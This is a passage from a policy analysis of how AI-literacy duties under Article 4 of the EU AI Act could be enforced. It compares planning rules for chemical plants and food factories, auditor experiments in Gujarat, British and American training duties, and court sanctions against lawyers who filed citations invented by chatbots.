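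Licensing lets a regulator stop a person or firm from doing the work, a threat that Article 4 lacks. It also gives the regulator a list of firms to choose from when deciding which to visit. Article 26(2) will come closer to making a named person responsible once it applies, but the deployer would pay any fine, and neither the overseer nor her manager would answer to the authority personally.

Financial supervisors such as BaFin and the AFM already license firms, keep files on them and can ask about a scoring tool during a routine visit. The Bundesnetzagentur has no such relationship with most of the offices that use chatbots.

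## Do management-based environmental rules change what firms do?

An authority that has little contact with the firms it supervises can still require each one to study its own risks, write a plan and keep records. American regulators have imposed such duties on chemical plants and food factories since the 1990s. Researchers can measure pollution and count cases of food poisoning, so there is better evidence on the effects of these rules than on those of competence rules in finance.

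### When planning rules make sense

The usual justification for such rules comes from Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*. They compare management-based regulation with requiring a specific technology, such as a certain filter on a factory's chimney, and with limiting what leaves the chimney.

A compulsory filter works well if factories are much alike and their methods change slowly, because one solution suits them all. An emissions limit works well if the regulator can measure emissions cheaply, even if the factories differ widely. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based rules is strongest when factories differ widely or their methods change quickly, and emissions are expensive to measure.

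| | Regulator can measure results cheaply | Regulator cannot measure results cheaply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms are alike and change slowly | Fixed technology or limits on results | Fixed technology |
| Firms differ or change fast | Limits on results | Management-based rules |

Food processing belongs in the bottom right corner. Inspectors cannot see or smell most bacteria, and laboratory tests may take longer than fresh meat can be kept. Firms also differ, even within a narrow trade. The US food regulator noted that no two fruit juice producers had the same suppliers, methods or buildings.

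Management-based rules also suit staff competence with AI, because the firms range from florists to banks and ignorance leaves little evidence. The tools can also change overnight when a provider updates a model.

But the theory also assumes that firms understand their own risks better than the regulator does, and for AI this is only partly true. A chemical engineer knows which valve tends to stick. An insurance broker knows what her letters should say, but she did not build the chatbot she uses and may not know how often it invents a figure. A regulator that collected reports of mistakes from many firms could know more than she does. A bank that developed its own scoring tool is more like the chemical plant, so a planning duty would probably work better there than at the broker's office, unless somebody gave brokers a list of typical errors to start from.

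Coglianese and Lazer further assume that the government has a general idea of its goal, even if it cannot measure progress. For toxic chemicals, the goal is clearly to have fewer of them in the river. The AI Act's aim that people should use AI "in an informed way" is harder to turn into a plan. Coglianese and Lazer conclude by warning that the conditions that make other kinds of rule impractical may also make it hard for officials to tell what good management is, which applies strongly to AI literacy.

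### Why a firm might plan and then do nothing

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs a firm Cp. Carrying out the plan brings a gain or loss M, which the firm learns only after it has planned, so beforehand it relies on the expected value, E(M). The expected penalty is P1 for not planning and P2 for planning but not acting. A firm that doesn't plan therefore loses P1, one that plans but doesn't act loses Cp + P2, and one that plans and acts ends up with M − Cp.

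Without penalties, a firm plans only if the gain it expects from acting on the plan, E(M), is greater than the cost of planning, Cp. It then acts only if the gain, M, turns out to be positive. For the consumer lender with 200 employees, analysing training needs costs about €700 in working time. If the lender expects to gain €500 by acting on the analysis, it will do the analysis only if the expected penalty for skipping it is more than €200.

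Suppose the law does make the lender plan, and the lender finds that its ten credit officers need a four-hour course. The course would cost €1,400 in working time and save the firm €1,000 by preventing bad decisions. Rejected applicants would also benefit, but the lender does not count that. Running the course would lose it €400, so it will run the course only if it expects to lose more than that by ignoring its own plan. If the authority reviewed one firm in 66 each year, as in the estimate for the Dutch financial regulator, and always spotted the breach, the fine would have to be more than €26,400 for a single year's risk to outweigh the €400.

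Requiring firms to plan is therefore enough only if they find it profitable to act on the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think that in most cases neither planning nor acting is profitable for the firm, and that the regulator must then enforce both. But enforcing action can discourage planning. In their example, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and an equal chance that it will reveal a measure that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million. If nobody can force the firm to carry out the costly measure, planning is worth $100,000 to it, before the cost of planning. If the regulator can, planning is worth minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. A lawyer who advises a lender to keep its needs analysis short reasons the same way.

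### The argument extended to AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025) applied this reasoning to AI in general in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that regulators cannot set adequate fixed limits, or "guardrails", for AI in advance. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by postcode. A "leash" instead leaves room to explore, but works only under continuing supervision.

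Under their proposal, firms that develop or use risky AI would document what each system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, monitor it and correct it. Regulators or outside auditors would review these records. They suggest deciding which uses need a leash by asking whether a person doing the same task would face regulation, and what the worst outcome could be. A streaming service might lose a subscriber over a bad film recommendation, while a self-driving delivery car might injure somebody. Article 4 covers both the lender's scoring tool and the florist's slogans, but by this test only the scoring tool needs a leash.

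Staff training is a small part of the proposal, though Coglianese and Crum expect almost any required plan to include it. They compare it to retraining airline pilots when cockpit technology changes. One of their cases shows the limits of training. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. The driver did not need training to know she should watch the road, so closer supervision would have been more useful. Coglianese and Crum also think an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night.

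Their evidence that such rules work comes from pollution and food safety, not AI, and they stress that firms may "go through the motions" of planning if nobody audits them. The environmental programmes are therefore the best available test of their argument.

### Massachusetts: a plan that nobody has to carry out

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace how the chemicals move through the plant, look for ways to use less, and send planning reports to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan. Firms need not carry out their plans, and neighbours and campaigners cannot read them because the law treats the plans as confidential business information.

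This is almost the reverse of the amended Article 4, which requires firms to take measures but not to write a plan. The Massachusetts rules are worded about as openly, requiring firms to show "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate their options. But the planner must sign a statement that the plan meets the state's criteria, and no one has to sign anything similar for a firm's AI training.

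Officials can rely on the planners instead of judging each plan from scratch. But, as Coglianese and Lazer point out about private certifiers in general, the planners have a reason to be lenient because their clients choose and pay them.

Many firms acted on their plans anyway. In a 1997 evaluation that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 per cent of the surveyed plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found through planning. The state reported that firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41 per cent between 1990 and 1999 and that toxic emissions fell by 87 per cent, more than the national average. It credited the Act with at least part of the improvement. But other New England states without comparable programmes also beat the national average, so some of the decline would probably have happened without the Act.

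The state described the planning as a way to find reductions that "make economic sense" for the firms. This is realistic, because a plant that wastes less solvent also buys less of it. Some AI training also pays for itself, such as a session that stops clerks from sending customers invented figures. Training credit officers to notice applicants whom the scoring tool wrongly rejects may not pay for itself, because the lender rarely learns which rejected applicants would have been good customers. A duty to plan would therefore help the lender more than those applicants.

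### Chemical plants: a plan that inspectors can enforce

After an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began looking for new ways to prevent such disasters. In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Risk Management Program, which covers more than 15,000 facilities that use certain toxic or flammable chemicals. Each must analyse what could go wrong, set up a management plan to prevent releases and prepare for emergencies. A waterworks that stores chlorine, for example, would have to work out how a leak could start and how its staff should respond.

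The programme is far more specific than the Massachusetts law. Plants must write clear instructions for eight matters, including start-up, temporary operations, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections, and must train their operators in them. They must also follow their own plans, and the EPA and state agencies may inspect without notice to check both the plans and whether plants follow them. The EPA has also tried using private auditors, including engineers who work for insurers.

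An inspector can therefore find a breach without deciding what a safe plant looks like. She can read the shutdown instructions and ask an operator to explain them. If the explanation doesn't match the instructions, the plant has failed to meet a standard it wrote itself. The AI equivalent would be a lender whose credit officers never received the four-hour course its own plan provides for.

The programme's design is stronger than the evidence of its results. Coglianese and Lazer reported general agreement that this programme and a similar one for worker safety had improved practice, and noted support from both industry and unions. They also cited a 40 per cent fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997, but nearly all of that decade came before the EPA's rule, so the fall is very weak evidence of the rule's effect. Serious accidents are also rare, so a plant can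 go years without one however badly it plans.

Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* summarises research presented at a Harvard workshop. Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities and found that accident rates depended on economic conditions and the surrounding community as well as regulation. One participant guessed that the paperwork took managers close to 100,000 hours a year, which is less than seven hours per plant, but put the total cost at tens of millions of dollars.

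### What inspectors found in food factories

Food safety rules have a fuller inspection record. In the late 1990s the United States began requiring meat, poultry and fish processors to identify the points where food could become unsafe, set limits for each, monitor them and keep records. The restaurant that lists its own hazards and logs its checks follows the same method.

The US Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year and usually examined one product line. In about half of the inspections that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply.

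The Department of Agriculture had far more staff, with inspectors at every meat and poultry plant. But those inspectors had learned to check carcasses by sight and smell, and could not judge whether a hazard analysis was scientifically sound. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review every plan. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 cases the hazard analysis was incomplete.

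Yet the food apparently became safer. Salmonella was about 10 to 60 per cent less common in samples of meat and poultry than before, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes. Even an incomplete plan may have led managers to check dirty equipment for the first time.

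An official who saw only the inspection reports would have judged the programme a failure, but the salmonella samples gave reason to doubt that. The authorities that enforce Article 4 will have similar reports, on whether firms did an analysis and held a course, but nothing equivalent to the samples.

The food record also raises the question of whether regulators would have the expertise to enforce AI literacy duties. A market surveillance officer who knows about product safety can check that a training plan exists and that people attended. To judge whether the plan covers the right risks, she would have to understand both the scoring tool and a credit officer's work. The Bundesnetzagentur would need people who could make that judgment for every kind of office that uses a chatbot.

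### Comparing states with and without planning laws

The strongest evidence on planning laws comes from comparing many places at once. During the 1990s, fourteen American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in pollution at plants that came under these laws with changes at other plants. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected all plants alike, such as a recession or a new federal rule.

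Bennear found that total toxic releases fell more at plants under planning laws. These plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, such as by using less of a chemical instead of filtering it out afterwards. Coglianese and Nash report that, in a related chapter, she calculated that regulated plants had cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) more than comparable plants.

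Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, which covers plants belonging to large listed companies between 1991 and 2001, similarly found that those in states with compulsory planning and reporting adopted more pollution prevention measures. The effect differed between types of policy.

These comparisons could mislead because states chose whether to pass a planning law, and a state whose voters care about pollution may also have stricter inspectors and more active campaigners. A good comparison accounts for lasting differences between states, but not for a change in public opinion that led to both the law and cleaner factories. The New England figures are evidence that this is a real concern.

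The data also come from the plants themselves, which report their releases to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. A manager who knows that officials will read the plan may choose lower estimates. Reported releases can also rise without any real increase, since a plant that studies its chemicals for the first time may discover leaks it had never reported. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on pollution-prevention plans, makes the similar point that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulator can verify them.

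Plants have to report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount of it. If a plant's use drops just below that threshold, it can stop reporting the chemical, and its releases appear to fall to zero in the register. Bennear therefore also examined whether regulated plants reported fewer chemicals.

The effect may not last, either. Firms probably find the cheapest savings, such as fixing a leaking pipe, in their first plan and have less to find in later ones. If so, the laws would do most of their good in the early years and then become routine. Participants at the Harvard workshop instead expected the largest gains to come late, when engineers used what they had learned to design a new product or production line. Researchers can use a yearly register of releases to follow the same plants and see which happened.

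Another study from the workshop shows how easily a programme can be credited with progress made before it began. The EPA and the metal-finishing industry started a voluntary scheme in 1998, and more than 300 firms that joined could show reductions since 1992. Jason Scott Johnston found that many of these reductions came before the scheme existed, and concluded that its effect was limited at best. A firm that starts counting its AI courses in 2026 could likewise credit them with a distrust of chatbots that its staff had already learned by using them.

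The workshop participants also disagreed about what drives improvement. Robert Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills in four countries had found that committed managers got better environmental results than reluctant ones. If commitment causes the improvement, forcing an indifferent manager to write a plan will achieve little, and voluntary certification to a standard such as ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, may mostly identify managers who were already committed.

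### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The Massachusetts planners and the EPA's private auditors raise the question of whether a firm's own checker can be independent. The Indian state of Gujarat offers an unusually direct test. Since 1996 it has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly emissions audit, with three visits spread over the year. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

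But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the others under the old one.

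| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

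In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the engineering colleges, which typically took their samples within two weeks of the audit. To compare honesty under both systems, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors this might happen.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, apparently to avoid attention. Under the new system, the share of false reports was 23 percentage points (80 per cent) lower, at about 6 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

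The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, independent teams measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely plants' readings typically spread around the average). The average reduction was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants also risked the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

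Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of higher pay or repeat checks. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If the plant still chose the auditor, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checks. They also caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

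The result is relevant to AI literacy wherever an employer buys training from a company that also certifies that the employees have passed. That company has the same reason to please its customer as an auditor in Gujarat does. But better auditors would help much less in Germany, which has no fine for breaching Article 4. In Gujarat, the regulator already punished heavy polluters often, so accurate reports made a penalty more likely.

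### A second reading

The Gujarat checks depended on the fact that two teams sampling the same pipe within a couple of weeks should get roughly the same result, which both can compare with a legal limit. A second examiner could question a clerk ten days after her AI course, but would probably ask different questions, and no validated workplace test exists for marking her answers as a pass or a fail.

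The same gap would make it difficult to evaluate Article 4 as Bennear evaluated the state planning laws. Researchers could compare European countries before and after supervision began, because Germany's supervisors have had their powers since the summer of 2026 while some other countries are still passing their laws. But they would need a yearly measure of competence at each firm, comparable to the Toxics Release Inventory's data on chemicals.

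Some effects of staff competence show up in a firm's records. A bank can look up how often its loan officers overruled the scoring tool and whether the borrowers they approved repaid their loans. It cannot know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and a broker's office has no record of the chatbot errors its clerks caught or missed. Such figures also depend on the tool as well as on staff competence, since a better chatbot makes fewer mistakes for an untrained clerk to pass on.

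That leaves the things firms already count, such as courses held and hours attended. An evaluator could easily show that these rose after supervision began. But a law that pushes firms to hold courses will raise the number of courses even if nobody learns anything. River pollution was a better test of laws that pushed factories to write plans, because writing a plan could not by itself make a river cleaner.

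## Where have competence duties been enforced after something went wrong?

Safety inspectors and judges have no register of competence either, but they regularly penalise employers for poor training and lawyers for filing material invented by a chatbot. Their cases usually begin with an obvious problem, such as an injured worker or a citation to a nonexistent court decision. The inspectors and judges then work backwards to establish what the people involved knew and who should have taught them.

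### British safety law

Section 2(2)(c) of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to provide the information, instruction, training and supervision necessary to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", their employees' health and safety at work. The same duty applies to chemical works and florists, and it specifies no training hours, subjects or tests. In that respect it is as open-ended as Article 4, but it states what the training is for, so an inspector can ask whether the training was enough to keep people safe.

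"Reasonably practicable" has had a settled meaning since a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take, and may leave it out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. A warehouse that lets a new employee drive a forklift truck after a ten-minute video would fail this test, because the burden of a proper course is small compared with the risk of crushing a colleague.

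Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts the burden of proof on the employer in cases about a duty to do what is reasonably practicable: "it shall be for the accused to prove" that it could not reasonably have done more. This is unusual, because breaches of the Act are crimes and prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime. In 1975 an MP asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution, but the minister, Harold Walker, refused. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary proceedings, he said that defendants will already have considered what is practicable as part of their duty. The same reasoning could apply to firms under Article 4, which requires them to take their staff and the context of use into account.

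At trial, the prosecution must first prove that the employer exposed people to a material risk. In 2008, in a case about a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned, the House of Lords held that prosecutors need not identify the precaution the employer should have taken. The employer must then show that it probably did all it reasonably could. Lawyers writing in the safety magazine SHP (2023) report that clients often ask after an injury whether they had done enough, and that they begin their answer with section 40, which places this burden on the employer. Data protection law puts a similar burden on organisations sued for damages, but an employer that fails to meet it in a health and safety prosecution can be convicted of a crime.

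In *R v Nelson Group Services (Maintenance) Ltd* (1998), a jury convicted an employer after its gas fitter left a fitting in a customer's home in a dangerous state. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether the company had done everything reasonably practicable to prevent the mistake. That depended on whether the fitter had the right skills and instruction, a safe method of work and adequate supervision. If he had, the company was not guilty merely because he was careless on one occasion.

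Under Article 4 an employer hardly needs this defence, because the authority probably has to prove the breach.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's main safety regulator, has completed roughly 200 to 300 prosecutions in most recent years and won over 90% of them. These figures cover every kind of safety offence, and poor training is often one failing among several, so the number of training cases is unclear. Employers must report deaths and specified injuries, so the regulator does not have to discover most serious accidents itself. Its inspectors can also order an employer to train its forklift drivers before anyone gets hurt.

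Deaths at work fell from more than 650 a year when the Act became law to fewer than 200, according to the safety lawyers Elliott and Appleby. They credit the Act but accept that other social and economic trends may have contributed. Britain has also lost most of its mines and much of its heavy industry since 1974, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of training.

### Checking that workers understood

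American chemical plants have a more specific duty. Under *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR, the official online text of US federal regulations, an employer must ensure that each worker who operates a hazardous process has received and understood the training. The employer must record the worker's identity, the training date and how it verified that the worker understood. It must also provide refresher training at least every three years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this rule, which is the worker-safety counterpart of the EPA's Risk Management Program.

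The plant chooses how to verify understanding, for example by giving a written test or watching an operator shut down a pump. OSHA has explained that the training must have goals, and that the employer must afterwards evaluate whether workers understood the subjects or acquired the skills. A list of only names and dates is therefore incomplete, and an inspector can see this without knowing what a competent operator should know.

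The consumer lender's list of 192 people who had watched a video to the end would clearly fail this standard. A record that a credit officer had correctly overruled the scoring tool on three practice cases would probably comply. The rule's weakness is that it sets no pass mark, so an employer could verify understanding with a very easy quiz.

Construction firms have a similar duty to train workers who might fall and to keep a signed certificate for each one. They must retrain any worker they have reason to believe has not understood the training. OSHA's inspectors cited employers for about 2,000 violations of this rule in the year to September 2024, making it one of their ten most-cited rules. The maximum fine for a serious violation in 2025 was $16,550. Inspectors can enforce the rule without waiting for an accident, because they can see who is working on a roof and ask for the certificate.

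After a disaster, investigators look at training among other possible causes. In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting it, and the escaping fuel exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. OSHA fined BP more than $21 million for hundreds of violations. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but cannot issue fines, found that the refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to 8 and had no simulator on which operators could practise abnormal start-ups. It also found faulty instruments and exhausted operators, so better training alone might not have prevented the explosion.

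### What courts expect of lawyers

Lawyers had a general duty of competence long before they began using chatbots. The American Bar Association's model rules require the knowledge, skill and thoroughness that a client's case reasonably needs. Under a 2012 change to a comment on that rule, lawyers should also keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The model rules bind lawyers only in states that have adopted them, but most states have done so in some form.

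The American Bar Association applied its professional conduct rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Lawyers need not become experts, but they must have a reasonable understanding of what the tool they use can and cannot do. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow their professional duties, including by training them. The opinion is advisory, but it addresses many of the same issues as Article 4 of the EU AI Act.

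American courts can also sanction lawyers over the filings they sign. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments are based on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers under this rule because their brief in *Mata v. Avianca* relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for breaches by its partners and employees, and it limits sanctions to what is needed to deter a repeat.

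The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a pupil (trainee) barrister challenged a council's refusal to house a homeless man and cited five decisions that did not exist. The council's solicitor searched for them and asked for copies. The law centre that had instructed the barrister sent a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

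The barrister denied using AI, and the court never established where the fake cases came from. It reasoned that she had either cited them deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. It did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were open questions about her supervision. It referred her to her regulator and asked the regulator to look at her supervisors too. The court could therefore act without deciding how much she understood about AI, whereas an authority enforcing Article 4 would have to decide that.

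The second case concerned a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank. The claimant had done his own legal research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor put the results before the court without checking them. A judicial assistant listed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. One of the 18 was attributed to the judge reading the papers. The court accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake, but referred him to his regulator as well.

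The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research, or who rely on somebody else's research, must check the results against authoritative sources. The court's sanctions range from public criticism, which will rarely be enough on its own, through costs orders to contempt proceedings and, for deliberate deception, referral to the police.

The court also concluded that the profession already had plenty of guidance on AI and that guidance alone was insufficient. It said that managing partners and heads of chambers (the offices that barristers share) must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands and follows their duties when using AI. The court will ask in future hearings whether they did. This requirement is much stricter than the amended Article 4.

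### How many cases, and what they cost

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to obtain. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

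The sanctions depend heavily on who filed the papers. A May 2026 version of the database lists 50 decisions dated between 22 April and 6 May. Lawyers were responsible in 18 and people without a lawyer in 28. Three of the other four concerned fake authorities in rulings by judges or an arbitrator.

| Outcome recorded by Charlotin | Lawyers | People representing themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sum of money to pay | 9 | 0 |
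| A warning or reprimand, without payment | 4 | 18 |
| An order to explain, with no sanction yet | 3 | 2 |
| Another outcome, or none recorded | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 28 |

The nine sums ranged from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500, which most law firms could easily pay. Courts also ordered training in four of the 50 cases. In one, Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and sent the case back to the trial court.

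Some penalties are much larger. In December 2025 an Illinois court sanctioned a law firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000, according to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes two other cases. In one, two sets of lawyers on the same side had to pay more than $94,000 of their opponents' costs. In the other, an Alabama court suspended a lawyer for three months and disqualified his firm from the case. The Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an expert called the $31,150 the highest such sum in Canada.

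The harshest professional penalty, removal from the register, came in an English case. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reports that a lawyer cited invented cases in his own disciplinary proceedings. Those proceedings followed his criminal conviction for employing someone who was not allowed to work in Britain, so it is hard to tell how much the citations contributed to the penalty.

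Judges treat similar errors differently. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeal in which the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those in other recent cases. The lawyer's response matters a good deal. Coale's *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (2026) reports a $2,500 sanction for a lawyer who filed fake citations and then answered the court's questions evasively. The Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) cites an Oregon case as evidence that a firm that is open about its mistake may escape sanctions.

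### Penalties for supervisors and firms

The decision closest to a literacy case is the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). In November 2025, the tribunal, which hears immigration appeals in Britain, considered two advisers.

One adviser had cited a single non-existent case and could only guess that he had clicked on the AI mode of a Google search. When the tribunal tried this itself, Google's AI produced names for the judges who had supposedly decided the case, and different names when the panel rephrased the question. The adviser had also uploaded official decision letters about his clients to ChatGPT, which the tribunal regarded as a breach of confidentiality. He had already reported himself to his regulators, so the tribunal made no referral.

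The other was a solicitor responsible for his firm's compliance. His brother, whom he first called a trainee and later a "very junior caseworker", had drafted a court document with four wrong authorities. The judge who received it could not find them, and recognised one as a garbled reference to one of his own decisions. The solicitor told the tribunal that his staff had no means of using AI at work. The panel replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI, and inferred that he had never warned his staff about it. The spreadsheet he offered as proof of who had worked on the case did not include the case.

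The tribunal referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. It held that supervisors must make sure their staff know the dangers of using general AI tools for legal work, and that a supervisor who lets a junior's fake citations through is probably more to blame than a lawyer who fails to check his own. An authority enforcing Article 4 could ask the same questions about warnings, checks and records, but the judge in this case had reason to ask them only because the document contained fake cases.

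American judges have also started to sanction managers. In April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026), a federal judge in California fined a lawyer $1,001, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague. The judge may have chosen that amount because lawyers in California must report most sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar. The judge also ordered the lawyer to take four hours of training and send the order to every lawyer and paralegal in his firm. Bloomberg Law described such a case as apparently rare.

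Other courts have required changes inside law firms. A judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). A judge in Kansas fined three lawyers a total of $11,000 and told one of them to file a certificate of his firm's internal procedures, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). A judge can check whether the certificate was filed, but not whether anyone follows the procedures.

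Good procedures do not always work. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes a lawyer who filed non-existent citations even though his firm required lawyers to check AI research personally. He knew the rule and admitted breaking it. Courts punish carelessness in such cases, and even well-trained people can be careless.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) expected the publicity around the 2023 *Mata* case to deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, but later called this assumption naive. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. The press reported the *Ayinde* ruling widely in June 2025, yet the Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of that year.

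The worldwide figures have since started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November, a pace that would bring the fourth quarter to about 200. The latest figures are probably too low, because he finds some cases late. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in his database at the end of 2025, but subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total now leaves 944 from earlier years. The fall of almost a fifth between the first and third quarters could therefore shrink as he adds more cases.

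Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, not to sanctions. The American figures are consistent with this. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 19 per cent of the 2025 cases that Langham counted and 9 per cent of the 2026 cases, and the share that led to a disciplinary referral fell from 11 to 3 per cent. Some of the 2026 cases were still open, so the true decline in penalties is smaller, but a rise in the share of errors punished does not explain why errors began to fall.

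Lawyers may still have learned to check their citations. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96 per cent of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 used AI on the job, up from 80 per cent a year earlier, so AI use was rising while fewer invented cases reached the courts. If sanctions caused the decline, errors by lawyers should have fallen faster than errors by people who represent themselves, who usually get only a warning, but the quarterly totals do not separate the two groups.

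The barrister Matthew Lee's count of UK cases involving false AI citations has kept rising, from 76 in early September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by the end of October. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that the list includes suspected and disputed cases. He attributes 18 per cent of the entries to lawyers and 64 per cent to people or companies without a lawyer, whom the threat of a professional disciplinary hearing cannot deter.

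Errors are also becoming harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of the law. To catch these, someone has to read the decision, not just look up its name. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* argues that it is harder still to prove that a lawyer contributed no judgement to a document she signed. Subtler errors could therefore be increasing unnoticed even as the count of invented cases falls.

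### Why the courts can do it

A fake citation is easier to recognise as a breach than almost anything else in this history. Any two judges who search for the case will fail to find it, and the lawyer could have run the same search before filing. Free tools can now check all the citations in a document against court records.

Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for fake citations, because a discredited brief helps their client and they can ask for their costs. The ABA Journal reports that American courts have also faulted lawyers for missing them in the other side's papers. The judge reads the same papers and can already sanction the lawyer who signed them.

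Some courts now make lawyers certify their citations. The Upper Tribunal's judicial review form requires them to confirm that each authority they cite exists, can be found under its citation and supports the argument. Anyone who signs falsely should expect to be referred to the regulator. Florida has introduced a similar requirement, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

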